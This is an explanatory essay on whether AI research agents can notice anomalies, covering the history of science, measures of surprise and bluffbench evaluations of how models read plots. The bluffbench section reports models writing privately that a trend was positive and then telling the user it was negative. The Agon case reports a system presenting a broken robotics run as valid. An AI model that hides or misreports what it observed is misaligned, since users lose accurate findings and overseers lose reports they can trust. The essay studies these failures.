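# Can AI research agents learn to notice anomalies and direct their own inquiry?

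## What it means to notice an anomaly and direct an inquiry

An AI research agent is a language model that runs experiments, reads sources and reports findings with little human help. Much of research follows a plan, and agents can follow plans. But sometimes a result is unexpected, and someone has to notice it, take it seriously and decide what to do next. How much research people can sensibly hand over to agents depends partly on whether agents can do this.

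*Agon* (2026) describes an autonomous research system meant to work across many disciplines. In one robotics case, the system trained a policy, a program that chooses a robot's movements, and did not notice that the policy never touched its target object in 1,280 episodes. Every episode was recorded as completing normally. Videos from the system's robotics experiments showed objects floating and grippers closing on empty air, but the system treated the footage as ordinary evidence and kept reporting the run as valid.

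An agent that stopped to ask how an episode can complete normally without contact might have guessed that the completion flag records only that time ran out, or that the simulator placed the object out of reach. It could have settled either guess in a few minutes, and the answer would have changed how useful all 1,280 episodes are.

Agents do sometimes respond this way. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes runs in which agents reported that their operator's checking program crashed because it still contained blank placeholders. Another agent noticed that two benchmark files were identical byte for byte, and another found that one of the operator's routines produced invalid gradients at a certain point and documented a fix. A crash is hard to miss, though, whereas the robot's log contained no error, only a pattern that made no sense to anyone who understood the task.

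### The loop and the plan

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. Engineers turn it into a research agent by running it in a loop. The model receives a description of the task and writes an action, such as a command to run a script. Software executes the command and adds the output to the text the model has received so far. The model reads the longer text and writes its next action, and the loop repeats until the model reports that the work is finished or the budget runs out. The surrounding software, called the scaffold, supplies the model's prompts, its tools and any memory that carries over when the model starts on a new text.

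The loop lets each observation influence the next action, but does not guarantee that it will. Suppose two agents each have twenty papers to read on whether a training method works. One might summarise them in order and then write its report. Its findings would have no effect on its actions, which could all have been listed before it opened the first paper. The other might notice that a figure in the third paper contradicts one in the first, and put the list aside to look for the raw data behind both. Both agents run the same loop and may produce equally fluent reports. To tell them apart, we have to ask whether each action would have changed if the previous result had been different.

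Working through a plan in order is often right. The plan helps the agent cover the whole question, and an agent that pursued every oddity would finish nothing. But to direct its own inquiry, the agent must be able to leave the plan when a finding warrants it.

### The steps of an inquiry

An anomaly is an observation that is improbable given the observer's current beliefs and that may show those beliefs to be wrong. To learn from one, an investigator must have an expectation, notice that the result does not match it, follow up on the mismatch, and revise their beliefs if it persists. The investigator must also choose which test to run next and, more broadly, which question is worth pursuing.

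The historian of science Thomas Kuhn gave the classic account of how these steps are connected. In *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he says discovery begins when scientists become aware that nature has violated an expectation. They then explore the anomaly at more or less length, and the process ends only when theory has changed so far that the anomalous result is the expected one. Precise expectations help, because "Anomaly appears only against the background provided by the paradigm", the paradigm being the body of theory and practice that a field takes for granted. *Agon* explains the robot case similarly, saying that the system had no internal model of what "expected" looked like and so had nothing to compare the 1,280 episodes with.

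Kuhn's examples show how an inquiry can succeed at one step and fail at the next. In 1895 the physicist Wilhelm Roentgen interrupted a routine study of cathode rays because a screen some distance from his shielded apparatus was glowing when it should not have been. Seven hectic weeks of experiments led him to discover X-rays. At least one other investigator had seen the same glow without discovering anything.

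Joseph Priestley ran follow-up tests on oxygen but never accepted that it was a distinct gas. He collected it in 1774 and took it for nitrous oxide. After more tests in 1775, he decided that it was common air with less than its usual share of phlogiston, the substance that chemists then believed burning bodies gave off. Antoine Lavoisier, who had suspected since at least 1772 that something was wrong with the phlogiston theory, concluded by 1777 that the gas was distinct.

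Both chemists at first missed the anomaly because the standard test for the "goodness" of air could not reveal it, however carefully they read the result. The test was to mix two volumes of a gas with one of nitric oxide over water and measure what remained. In these proportions, ordinary air and the new gas both left about one volume, so they identified the new gas as ordinary air. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide with the new gas, and almost nothing remained.

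To notice a mismatch, an agent has to know the domain and compare the result with what was expected. Following it up takes time away from the assigned goal, and revising a belief can mean giving up a conclusion already in the report. Agents fail at several of these steps. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) lists agents that ran the right experiment but missed the trend in its data. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes agents that judged a result correctly but left the headline claim unchanged. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents made only small changes of course after experiments had falsified their hypotheses.

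### What people do with the unexpected

Even registering the mismatch is hard. In *On the Perception of Incongruity*, Bruner and Postman (1949) showed playing cards to 28 students, for 10 milliseconds at first and then for longer, up to one second. Some were trick cards with the colours reversed, such as a red six of spades. The students recognised normal cards at 28 milliseconds on average and trick cards at 114, and they still failed to recognise about one trick card in ten at one second. All but one student reported a trick card as a normal one at least once. Half the students reported an in-between colour for the red spades and clubs, such as purple or "rusty black".

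Some students had what Bruner and Postman call a "sense of wrongness" before they could name what was wrong. Six complained that the suit symbols pointed the wrong way. They were right, and this detail was enough to reveal the trick, but two of them never identified their cards. Students needed 360 milliseconds to recognize a trick card if it was the first card they saw, but only 84 if they had already seen two or three trick cards. Practice on normal cards did not produce a similar improvement.

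Bruner and Postman concluded that people resist perceiving what they do not expect. The recognition times they measured are better supported than that conclusion. Unfamiliarity alone would also slow recognition. The entry *On the Perception of Incongruity* in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists only one repeat of the experiment, by Horner and Tung in 2011. It describes the result as mixed and quotes their view that the findings do not fit the resistance interpretation.

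Working scientists seem to do better, at least in good laboratories. In *How scientists think*, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar reports on a year he spent with four leading molecular biology groups, recording their weekly meetings. He and Lisa Baker coded every finding from four meetings of one group. The researchers had predicted 22 of the findings, had not expected 18, and had made no prediction about the other 30. The unexpected findings led to 176 exchanges among the people in the room, nearly ten per finding, while the expected ones led to 23, about one per finding. Ten of the unexpected findings contradicted the presenter's hypothesis, and eight of those led to a new one.

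The scientists attended to a surprise if it went against a core belief of the field or came late in a project. They ignored it if it came early and affected only an auxiliary assumption, the kind a researcher adds to get an experiment to work. Dunbar picked this group because it had plenty of both kinds of finding. He counted talk in meetings, so we can't tell much from his numbers about how many surprises led to further experiments. Trickett, Trafton and Schunn (2009) cite earlier work by Dunbar in which scientists who attended to anomalies were more likely to make progress than those who ignored them. That is a correlation, and able scientists may simply be more likely both to attend to anomalies and to make progress.

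Someone who notices an anomaly can still fail to learn from it in many ways. *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition* (Chinn and Brewer, 1993) sorts cases from the history of science and from classrooms into seven kinds of response. The responses differ in whether the person believes the data, can explain them, and changes the theory.

| Response | Believe the data? | Explain them? | Change the theory? | Historical case |
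|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | No | No | No | A conference on mass extinctions at which nobody mentioned the iridium that pointed to a meteor impact |
| Reject | No | Yes, as an error, chance or fraud | No | Astronomers who blamed Galileo's observations on his telescope |
| Exclude | Left open | No | No | Brownian motion, which scientists could assign to some other field |
| Hold in abeyance | Yes | Not yet | No | Mercury's orbit, which did not fit Newton's mechanics |
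| Reinterpret | Yes | Yes | No | The suggestion that the iridium had seeped down from limestone above |
| Adjust the periphery | Yes | Yes | At the edges | The claim that the moon's mountains lie inside a perfect transparent sphere |
| Change the theory | Yes | Yes | At the core | Chemists who gave up phlogiston for oxygen |

Chinn and Brewer (1998), in *An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science*, later added an eighth response, uncertainty about whether the data are valid.

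A good investigator needs all seven responses in the table and some sense of when each one fits. Chinn and Brewer quote the physicist Richard Muller's estimate that anyone who dismisses all claims of great new discoveries out of hand will be right 95% of the time. Mercury's orbit did eventually count against Newton's theory, but in Kuhn's view most such discrepancies are resolved by ordinary work. An investigator who treats every oddity as a discovery will raise many false alarms by reporting ordinary observations as anomalies.

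In *Your Strength as a Rationalist*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes noticing an anomaly and explaining it away. Someone in a chatroom asked for advice on behalf of a friend with chest pains, saying an ambulance crew had told the friend it was nothing and left without taking the friend to hospital. This confused Yudkowsky, who remembered reading that crews always had to take such callers to hospital. Then he recalled doctors who had stayed calm about symptoms that alarmed him, and he replied that if the paramedics thought it was nothing, it must be nothing. The friend had made the story up. Yudkowsky's explanation had "still felt a little forced", and he advises treating that feeling as a sign that either one's model or the story is false. More broadly, he argues that someone who can explain any outcome equally well knows nothing. This warning applies to language models, which can write a plausible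 account of almost any number.

### KEKADA, a program that dropped its plans

In the 1980s Deepak Kulkarni and Herbert Simon wrote KEKADA, a program that carried out several of these steps by rule. *The processes of scientific discovery* (Kulkarni and Simon, 1988) works from a detailed historical study of how the biochemist Hans Krebs discovered the way the liver makes urea. *Experimentation in Machine Discovery* (Kulkarni and Simon, 1990) explains how the program operates.

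Before each experiment, KEKADA sets an expectation, which for a numerical quantity is a lower and an upper bound. For an experiment with ornithine (an amino acid) and ammonia on slices of liver tissue, the bounds on the rate of urea production might be 2 and 10. If the result falls within the bounds, the program adjusts its confidence in the hypothesis it is testing and carries on. If the rate is 20, KEKADA permanently drops its current goals and restarts its whole procedure with the surprise as the input. It generates hypotheses about the surprise, picks one and proposes experiments, each with its own expectation, so another surprise can divert it again.

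It uses a small set of strategies to respond to a surprise. It may change the apparatus to try to magnify the effect, or test related substances to see how general the effect is. It may also leave out one ingredient at a time, examine the parts of a process separately, or look for a link with another anomaly.

In one run, KEKADA began with the surprising fact that ornithine produces ammonia in kidney tissue. Attempts to magnify the effect failed. Tests showed that other amino acids produced ammonia too, so the program turned to the general reaction. An experiment with alanine, chosen because it is cheap and reactive, fitted the hypothesis that oxygen takes part. KEKADA then collected data on one amino acid after another, until glutamic acid yielded less keto acid, one of the products, than the program expected from the earlier results. It stopped the survey and, suspecting that a side reaction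 was consuming the keto acid, added arsenite to block that reaction. It predicted that the output of ammonia would stay the same, but the output rose. This second surprise led, after one false start, to the idea that ammonia itself was reacting with something in the mixture. KEKADA combined ammonia with glutamic acid and got glutamine, which nobody before Krebs had known to play any part in metabolism.

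KEKADA's designers gave the program its initial surprise, three candidate reactions and the background chemistry. They also wrote its 43 heuristics, 15 of them specific to a field such as biochemistry, and its rules for setting expectations and choosing between hypotheses. The program had no laboratory, so a user entered the result of every experiment.

KEKADA also rediscovered the urea cycle, the structure of common alcohol and magneto-electric induction, so its rules probably fit more than one discovery. But scientists had already solved all these problems, and the surprises in the runs on Krebs's work were worth pursuing. Dropping current work to pursue each new surprise would be a much worse strategy in a laboratory where most surprises came from dirty glassware, and Kuhn counts some resistance to distraction among the strengths of normal science. Kulkarni and Simon concede that KEKADA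 as it stood "would not be a good experimental scientist", because the scientists they studied used other heuristics as well and could solve many more problems.

A language model already has much of the background knowledge that Kulkarni and Simon had to write into KEKADA. But it lacks KEKADA's fixed procedure of stating an expectation before every experiment and checking the result against it, unless someone builds that into the prompt or scaffold.

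## Measuring how surprising an observation is

KEKADA counted a result as surprising if it fell outside a pair of bounds. This rule cannot rank surprising results, which an investigator needs to do when there is time to follow up only one. Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, compare 18 ways to measure surprise and find no consensus on which is right. The two most relevant here are surprisal, which measures how improbable an observation was, and Bayesian surprise, which measures how far it moved the observer's beliefs.

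### Surprisal and Bayesian surprise

If an observer gave an observation D the probability P(D) before seeing it, then

surprisal = −log₂ P(D)

Surprisal is measured in bits. A fair coin landing heads has a surprisal of 1 bit, and an event with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of about 10 bits. Entropy is the average surprisal of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, which is the surprisal an observer should expect.

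A language model predicts text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) applies the formula above to the probability of the token that comes next. An engineer with access to these probabilities could compute a surprisal for every line of a log that an agent reads. But the surprisal would also depend on formatting and word choice, so an oddly written date might score higher than an impossible accuracy figure.

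Bayesian surprise requires a list of hypotheses. The observer starts with a degree of belief in each hypothesis M, the prior P(M), and uses Bayes' theorem to turn it into a posterior, P(M|D), after seeing the data. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, define surprise as the divergence of the posterior from the prior:

Bayesian surprise = Σ P(M|D) × log₂ [P(M|D) / P(M)]

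The sum runs over all hypotheses. If the observation changes no belief, every ratio is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the surprise is 0.

Surprisal and Bayesian surprise differ for a television screen showing random static. Suppose the screen has 1,000 pixels, each black or white with equal probability. Every frame has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and therefore a surprisal of 1,000 bits. Baldi (2002), in *A Computational Theory of Surprise*, points out that the static carries Bayesian surprise when it first appears, because it may be a sign of a storm, an earthquake or a toddler using the remote control. A few seconds later the viewer expects static, so further frames don't change their beliefs. An agent that sought out surprisal could watch the screen forever, which is known as the noisy-TV problem.

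To see the two measures at work on a research result, imagine an agent that is 95% sure its evaluation script is correct. It runs the script, and a small model outscores a large one. The agent thinks this would happen with probability 0.05 if the script is correct and 0.5 if it is broken. The overall probability of the result is

P(D) = 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0725

so its surprisal is about 3.8 bits. Belief that the script is correct falls to 0.0475 / 0.0725, or about 0.66, and belief that it is broken rises from 0.05 to about 0.34. The Bayesian surprise is

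0.66 × log₂(0.66 / 0.95) + 0.34 × log₂(0.34 / 0.05) ≈ 0.61 bits

If the large model had won as expected, the surprisal would have been 0.1 bits and the Bayesian surprise 0.01. (Averaging Bayesian surprise over the possible results before running a test gives the test's expected information gain.)

Suppose the agent tries another pair of models and the small one wins again. The second upset has a surprisal of 2.3 bits, lower than the first, because the agent already half suspects the script. But it lowers the agent's belief in the script more than the first did, from 0.66 to 0.16, and its Bayesian surprise is 0.75 bits. An agent that ranked results by surprisal would put the first upset ahead of the second, even though the second is more informative.

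These figures depend on a convention. Baldi's paper swaps the prior and the posterior in the formula, which gives the first upset 0.37 bits instead of 0.61. Either version works for ranking results, as long as every result is scored with the same one.

Some evidence suggests that human attention follows Bayesian surprise. Itti and Baldi recorded the eye movements of eight people watching 50 video clips and scored each part of the picture by how much it would surprise a simple model of early vision. They found that 72% of gaze shifts went to places more surprising than average. The surprise score predicted gaze nearly 20% better than the next best measure, which detected outliers. The model tracked only features such as colour and motion, so we can learn little from the experiment about how people react to a surprising scientific result.

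Surprise also depends on how the observer describes what happened. In *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing*, Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues (2016) give the example of a viewer who turns on the television and finds either CNN or the BBC. To someone who knows no English and has heard of neither, both are channels in a foreign language, so it makes very little difference which one is on.

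For the robot policy that never touched its target, the surprisal would have depended on how an agent described the log. Each episode ended normally, so no single entry had much surprisal. But even if the agent had expected contact in only one episode in a hundred, the probability of no contact in 1,280 independent episodes would have been about 1 in 390,000, a surprisal of 18.6 bits. The agent would have had to think of counting contacts to calculate this.

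Bayesian surprise has its own weakness, which is that experienced observers become hard to surprise. In the simple cases that Baldi works through, the surprise of each new data point shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of points so far. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Information Surprise*, call such an observer "stubborn". Their example is the J particle, which Samuel Ting's group discovered in 1974. It lived far longer than other particles of its class, but physicists had already measured so many lifetimes that one more measurement would hardly have changed their beliefs about lifetimes in general.

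Two of the 18 definitions are meant to correct for this. Confidence-corrected surprise compares the observer's current beliefs with those of a novice who has seen only the new result. Bayes factor surprise measures how much more probable the result was under the observer's original prior than under current beliefs, so it tests whether the world has changed. Wang and colleagues object that both depend on a suitable prior for the novice, which is hard to choose.

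The J particle seems unsurprising only to a physicist whose hypotheses are all about typical lifetimes. If one hypothesis is that a new kind of matter exists, the same measurement changes the physicist's beliefs a lot. (The particle turned out to contain a new quark.) So the physicist's stubbornness comes at least partly from considering too few hypotheses.

### When the true explanation is not on the list

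Bayes' theorem distributes belief only among the hypotheses the observer has listed. If the true hypothesis is missing, the listed ones still receive all the belief, however badly they predicted the result.

Suppose an agent has two explanations for how a training run is behaving, and then sees something that had a probability of one in a million under either. The surprisal is about 20 bits, but the Bayesian surprise is zero because the observation favours neither explanation and so leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged. Itti and Baldi consider a case like this and count it in favour of their measure, Bayesian surprise. They call the outlier a false positive and a waste of attention because it cannot help the observer choose between the hypotheses. *Novelty or Surprise?* discusses a version of the same example and expresses doubt that theirs is the only or best Bayesian account of surprise.

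For an investigator, though, the outlier matters a great deal, because both explanations are probably wrong and the agent should look for a third. Baldi conceded in 2002 that data may stop being surprising while the whole class of models still needs major revision, and that how people recognise this when they have no alternative "remains elusive to modeling".

One remedy is to reserve some belief for "something I haven't thought of", which philosophers call the catch-all hypothesis. Suppose the agent gives the catch-all a 1% probability and assumes that, if it were true, the strange result would have a one in a thousand chance of occurring. Seeing the result then raises the agent's belief in the catch-all to 91%, and the Bayesian surprise is 5.6 bits, compared with zero without the catch-all.

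The agent has to invent the figure of one in a thousand, because a hypothesis that nobody has formulated makes no predictions. The hypothesis that the evaluation script is broken has the same problem on a smaller scale, because it covers many possible bugs. If broken scripts produced the upset with probability 0.1 instead of 0.5, belief that the script works would fall only to 0.90. If they always produced it, that belief would fall to 0.49.

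The philosopher Wesley Salmon suggested in 1990 that scientists should compare only the hypotheses they have formulated, since the catch-all drops out of the ratio between any two of them. But the ratio only shows which of the two is better, so both could still be bad.

Another approach is to compare the surprisal of the result with the surprisal the observer expected. Arbital's *Strictly confused* describes an observer who expects the outcome to be one they gave a probability of about 1%, but then sees one they gave 0.000001%. The observer can tell that something is wrong with their hypotheses before thinking of a better one.

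The mathematician Warren Weaver had proposed a measure of this kind in 1948. His surprise index divides the probability that the observer expected to see, on average, by the probability of what happened:

surprise index = (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²) / pᵢ

*A surprising result about surprise index* (Cook, 2024) illustrates the Weaver index with two cases. If all outcomes are equally likely, each has an index of 1, however rare it is. If someone counts the legs of a randomly chosen person, two legs has an index of about 1 and any other number has a large one. The statistician I. J. Good later generalised the index, and one of his logarithmic versions is surprisal minus entropy. The first upset in the script example has a Weaver index of about 12 and scores 3.4 bits on Good's version.

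| Observation | Surprisal | Expected surprisal | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frame of 1,000 random pixels on a screen known to show static | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits | 0 bits |
| The first time the small model beats the large one | 3.8 bits | 0.4 bits | 0.61 bits |
| A one-in-a-million result, when both hypotheses made a different result almost certain | 19.9 bits | Almost 0 bits | 0 bits |

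Bayesian surprise is zero both for the static and for the result that neither hypothesis can explain. The gap between actual and expected surprisal distinguishes them. *Significance testing with no alternative hypothesis* (Howard, 2009) bases a statistical test on a similar comparison. The test rejects a model if the observation is surprising relative to the other possible observations.

These indices can still miss an obvious pattern. Suppose a coin lands tails, tails, heads, heads, and repeats this for 100 flips. A fair coin produces every sequence of 100 flips with the same probability, so this one has a Weaver index of 1. To catch the pattern, someone has to choose a feature of the sequence and compare it with what a fair coin would produce.

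In 1980, the statistician George Box set out a general method now called a predictive check. The investigator works out what data the model predicts, picks some feature of the data, and checks whether the observed value lies far out in the tail of the predictions. For the coin, the model predicts 50 heads and 49.5 switches between heads and tails, and the observed values are 50 and 49. But the longest run of identical flips is two, and a fair coin would go 100 flips without a longer run only about once in a billion tries.

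So a predictive check can miss a problem if it measures the wrong feature, much as the standard test for the "goodness" of air could not distinguish oxygen from ordinary air. Later statisticians, including Donald Rubin and Andrew Gelman, developed checks that fit the model to the data and then simulate new data from it. These checks are convenient, but they use the same data to fit and test the model, so they tend to miss problems.

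A failed check doesn't identify a replacement for a model, but it gives the investigator a reason to look for one and to trust the model's estimates less in the meantime. Some Bayesians object that a failed check is no reason to drop a model, since every model makes some improbable predictions and the only thing to do with a bad model is replace it with a better one. Box answered that scientists have two jobs, estimating quantities while taking a model for granted and criticising the model. A failed check belongs to the second job.

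The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that in fundamental science the true explanation has usually been missing from the candidates scientists considered. Scientists often support a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if the truth is among the candidates. Stanford's main cases are the nineteenth-century theories of heredity by Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann. Each man failed to conceive of serious alternatives that the evidence of the time supported equally well and that later scientists took up. Stanford infers that today's theorists are probably in the same position.

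One reply is that science has grown so much that today's scientists have searched far more of the possibilities than Darwin could. Stanford answers that peer review and competition for grants may make modern science more conservative about new theories. Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger offer another reply in *The No Alternatives Argument* (2015). They show that if capable people look hard for an alternative and find none, this is some evidence, though perhaps weak, that few exist.

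Stanford's argument is about fundamental theories, and it applies much less to everyday research. An engineer who wonders why a script gives odd scores can draw on long experience of how scripts fail and can open the file and look. An agent that has tried all the usual explanations for a bug has better reason than Weismann had to think it has covered the possibilities.

### The cost of false alarms

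An agent that flags every improbable result will mostly flag ordinary ones. Suppose 1% of its observations are real anomalies, and its detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 observations, it will flag 80 of the 100 real anomalies and 495 of the 9,900 ordinary observations. Only 80 of its 575 flags, or about 14%, will be correct.

A more sensitive detector would hardly help. Even if it caught every real anomaly, only 17% of its alarms would be real. For half of its alarms to be real while it catches 80% of anomalies, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.8%. False alarms also become more likely as the agent runs more checks. Twenty independent checks, each with a 5% false alarm rate, will raise at least one false alarm on 64% of ordinary results.

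Whether 14% of alarms being real is good enough depends on how much time and computing each check takes and how much a real anomaly matters. If checking an alarm takes a minute, the agent needs about seven minutes to find each real anomaly, which is well worth it if the anomaly would have invalidated a week of experiments. If checking takes a day of scarce computing time, the agent will have to ignore most alarms.

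Investigators can screen out many false anomalies by testing flagged results a second time. If the second test has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, it will confirm 64 of the 80 real anomalies and only about 25 of the 495 false ones, so 72% of the twice-flagged results will be real. However, the agent will now miss 36 of the original 100 anomalies. The calculation also fails if the two tests share a fault, because the second will repeat the errors that fault caused in the first.

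### Telling error from discovery

In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment announced that neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light. The neutrinos went from CERN, near Geneva, to a detector under Italy's Gran Sasso mountain, about 730 kilometres away, and arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The team had three years of data, and the chance of a random fluctuation that large was roughly one in a billion.

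That figure ruled out bad luck, but not faulty equipment. Suppose that one experiment of this kind in a thousand has an undetected timing error of about the right size, and that the chance of relativity failing in this way is one in a million. Either would produce the observed result, so a timing error would still be a thousand times more likely. Physicists also had evidence from a supernova seen in 1987, whose neutrinos reached Earth within hours of its light. At the speed OPERA measured, they would have arrived about four years early. The supernova neutrinos had much lower energies than OPERA's, however, so the comparison was not conclusive.

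After looking for mistakes for months, the OPERA team asked other physicists to examine the result and did not propose a theory to explain it. They then repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses of neutrinos, to test whether they had misjudged when the neutrinos left. The neutrinos still arrived about 60 nanoseconds early. This ruled out that error, but the new run used the same timing equipment.

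The fault was in that equipment. A fibre-optic cable carrying the GPS time signal to the experiment's main clock was not properly connected, which delayed the signal by about 73 nanoseconds. A second fault, in a clock, partly cancelled the effect. In March 2012 ICARUS, another experiment in the same laboratory, reported neutrinos travelling at the speed of light, and OPERA's corrected measurement agreed.

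Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson had the opposite experience at Bell Labs in New Jersey in 1964. Their radio antenna picked up about 3.5 degrees more noise than they could account for. They suspected the equipment or its surroundings, and tested possible sources one by one. Pointing the antenna at New York made no difference. They taped over the riveted joints, removed a pair of pigeons and cleaned out the droppings, but almost all the noise remained. It was the same in every direction and in every season, which also made a source in the solar system or the galaxy less likely.

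They could recognise the anomaly because they had measured their equipment carefully. A few years earlier Edward Ohm, also at Bell Labs, had found about 3 degrees of excess noise with the same antenna. His margin of error was about as large as the excess, so he had no reason to think anything was wrong.

Penzias and Wilson had ruled out every explanation on their list. They learned the correct one through a colleague, Bernard Burke, who told Penzias about work at Princeton. Robert Dicke's group there had predicted that the hot early universe would have left a faint glow of radiation across the whole sky, and was building an instrument to look for it. Penzias and Wilson reported the excess noise in their 1965 paper and left the cosmology to a companion paper from Princeton.

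The Princeton explanation also predicted that other instruments would detect the radiation at other wavelengths, with the intensities expected of a body at a single temperature. A fault in the Bell Labs antenna would give no reason to expect this. Within a year, Peter Roll and David Wilkinson found the radiation at a second wavelength, using a different antenna. In 1990 the COBE satellite measured the spectrum across a wide range of wavelengths and found that it matched the prediction almost perfectly, at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero.

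## Whether models see irregularities they were not asked to look for

Investigators have to notice a strange result before they can weigh it, and people often miss what they are not looking for. In an experiment published in 1999, people watched a film of two teams passing a basketball and counted one team's passes. About half of them missed a person in a gorilla suit who walked into the middle of the game and pounded their chest.

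In *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) adapted the experiment to data analysis. They made up a data set with the body mass index (BMI) of 1,786 people and the number of steps each took on one day. Plotting one against the other produced a picture of a waving gorilla. One group of students had to test three hypotheses, such as that women who take more steps have a lower BMI, and then say what else they could conclude. The other group only had to say what they concluded from the data. The odds of finding the gorilla were 4.8 times as high for students without hypotheses.

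Many of the students with hypotheses never plotted the data, because they could test all three by calculation. Unlike the people watching the film, they never had the gorilla in view. The result comes from only 33 students (p = 0.034), so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, replied that nobody can observe anything without a hypothesis. Yanai and Lercher (2021) answered that they meant only that it is often useful to explore a rich data set with an open mind, instead of or in addition to testing a specific hypothesis. Both claims could be true, because even a student with no hypothesis about steps and BMI had to know what a gorilla looks like to recognize one.

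In February 2025, Gohel gave the same data and the open question, without hypotheses, to ChatGPT 4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (*Your AI can't see gorillas*, 2025). Both models made scatter plots, reported averages and commented on the correlation, but neither mentioned the shape. Gohel then uploaded the plot as an image, but neither recognised the gorilla. ChatGPT replied that the points formed "an artistic pattern" and offered to redraw them with trend lines or small random shifts, which might have hidden the gorilla. Claude noticed curves and regularly spaced lines, and concluded that the data were probably artificial.

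Claude had drawn the plot by writing code for the user's browser to run, so it may not have received the image until Gohel uploaded it. Any test of whether a model notices something in a plot has to confirm that the model received the image.

### Plots that contradict expectations

Simon Couch and Sara Altman ran into this problem at Posit, a company that makes data analysis software. They were building an agent and wanted to check that it could see its own plots. They used mtcars, a data set about cars that comes with the programming language R and appears in thousands of examples online. In the real data, more powerful cars get fewer miles per gallon. Couch and Altman secretly reversed the horsepower values, so the plotted points sloped up instead of down. The agent still reported a strong negative relationship.

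*When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see* (Couch and Altman, 2025) describes bluffbench, an evaluation with 11 tests that alter well-known data sets and 13 that use invented data with misleading labels. In one of the invented sets, exam scores jump for students who studied between 20 and 25 hours a week, although a reader would expect scores to rise steadily with study time. The leading models of autumn 2025 described the altered data sets correctly only about 10% of the time, and the invented ones 50–65% of the time.

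An inability to read plots doesn't explain these scores. *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere* (Altman and Couch, 2026) reports that models correctly described 85–100% of plots with meaningless labels such as x and y. *Agents for correct transparent and reproducible data analysis* (Couch and Altman, 2026) describes another check, in which the agent ran code that plots a random number of points in a random colour. The agent correctly reported three cyan points, which it had no way to guess.

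Couch and Altman tried several ways to get models to report what was on the plot. They had a separate copy of the model, with no access to the conversation, describe the image while ignoring the labels. The copy got the trend right, but the main model usually doubted or ignored its description. When they put the correct answer at the start of the main model's reply, the model went on to contradict it. When they gave the model a private scratchpad, it wrote there that the association was, oddly, positive, but then told the user it was negative.

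So in at least some cases the model noticed the mismatch but didn't report it. This might be partly reasonable, because a model that can recall the real mtcars data accurately but has limited confidence in its reading of an image has grounds to doubt a surprising plot. But it should still have told the user about the conflict. Couch and Altman suspect that models prioritize making an analysis appear to go smoothly over being correct. The scratchpad fits that explanation, though it would also fit a model that had decided its first reading was wrong.

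In one of their interventions, they asked the model to write itself a memo describing only what the plot looked like before interpreting it. Accuracy on the invented data rose to 92%, but the memo made no difference on the altered versions of famous data sets, where the model's expectations were presumably much stronger.

Newer models do far better. *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots* (Couch and Altman, 2026) tracks the best score on the altered data sets by model release date. It rose from 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 to 33% for GPT-5.2 that December, 39% for a version of Gemma 4 in March 2026, 67% for Gemini 3.5 Flash in May and 73% for Claude Fable 5 in June. Fable 5 would probably have scored higher, but in most of the cases it failed, a safety filter had passed the question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Couch and Altman think any human data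 scientist would score near 100%.

Some of this gain could come from descriptions of bluffbench in the models' training data, but the improvement seems to extend beyond the published test. When Posit tried similar tricks in longer, more realistic sessions, they mostly failed to fool the models there too. In one variation, the model altered the data and then received a plot of the original data. It reliably noted that the plot looked as if nothing had changed.

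### Small faults in ordinary sessions

In July 2026 Posit published a harder evaluation, bluffbench2, with no trick in it. The agent works in what looks like an ordinary data analysis session. It can run R code, and its instructions tell it to prioritise correctness. The user first asks it to load a file and make a few plots and tables unrelated to the test. Automatic reminders clutter the conversation, as they do in real coding tools. Then the user asks for a plot that contains an artefact, an irregularity caused by how someone collected or processed the data.

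In one example, a scatter plot of patient data looks normal except that a few points lie exactly on a straight line, because one study site had filled in missing cholesterol values with estimates from a fitted equation. Other plots reflect a sensor stuck at one reading, wrongly joined tables, swapped columns, mixed units, or repeated measurements of one subject treated as measurements of different subjects.

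An agent earns a full point if it mentions the artefact when it presents the plot. If it does not, the user asks something like "what do you see in the plot?", and the agent earns half a point if it mentions the artefact then. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best score, 16%. In August Posit (2026) reported their score as 16.35% and added a score of 13.46% for Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. More capable models have come out since, and the top score on the first bluffbench rose by 28 percentage points between March and May 2026, so 16% may already be out of date.

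Every mention of the artefact earns at least half a point, so an agent with a score of 16.35% mentioned it in at most about 33% of the tests. In the rest, it never mentioned the artefact, even after the user asked what it saw.

Agents often added a fitted trend line to a plot without being asked, and seemed much less likely to notice the artefact when they did. The line may hide the artefact, or it may draw attention to the overall trend, much as the students' hypotheses drew attention away from the gorilla. But the agents chose when to add a line, so they may have added one mostly to plots whose artefacts were hard to spot anyway. Showing agents the same plots with and without a line would show whether the line itself makes artefacts harder to notice.

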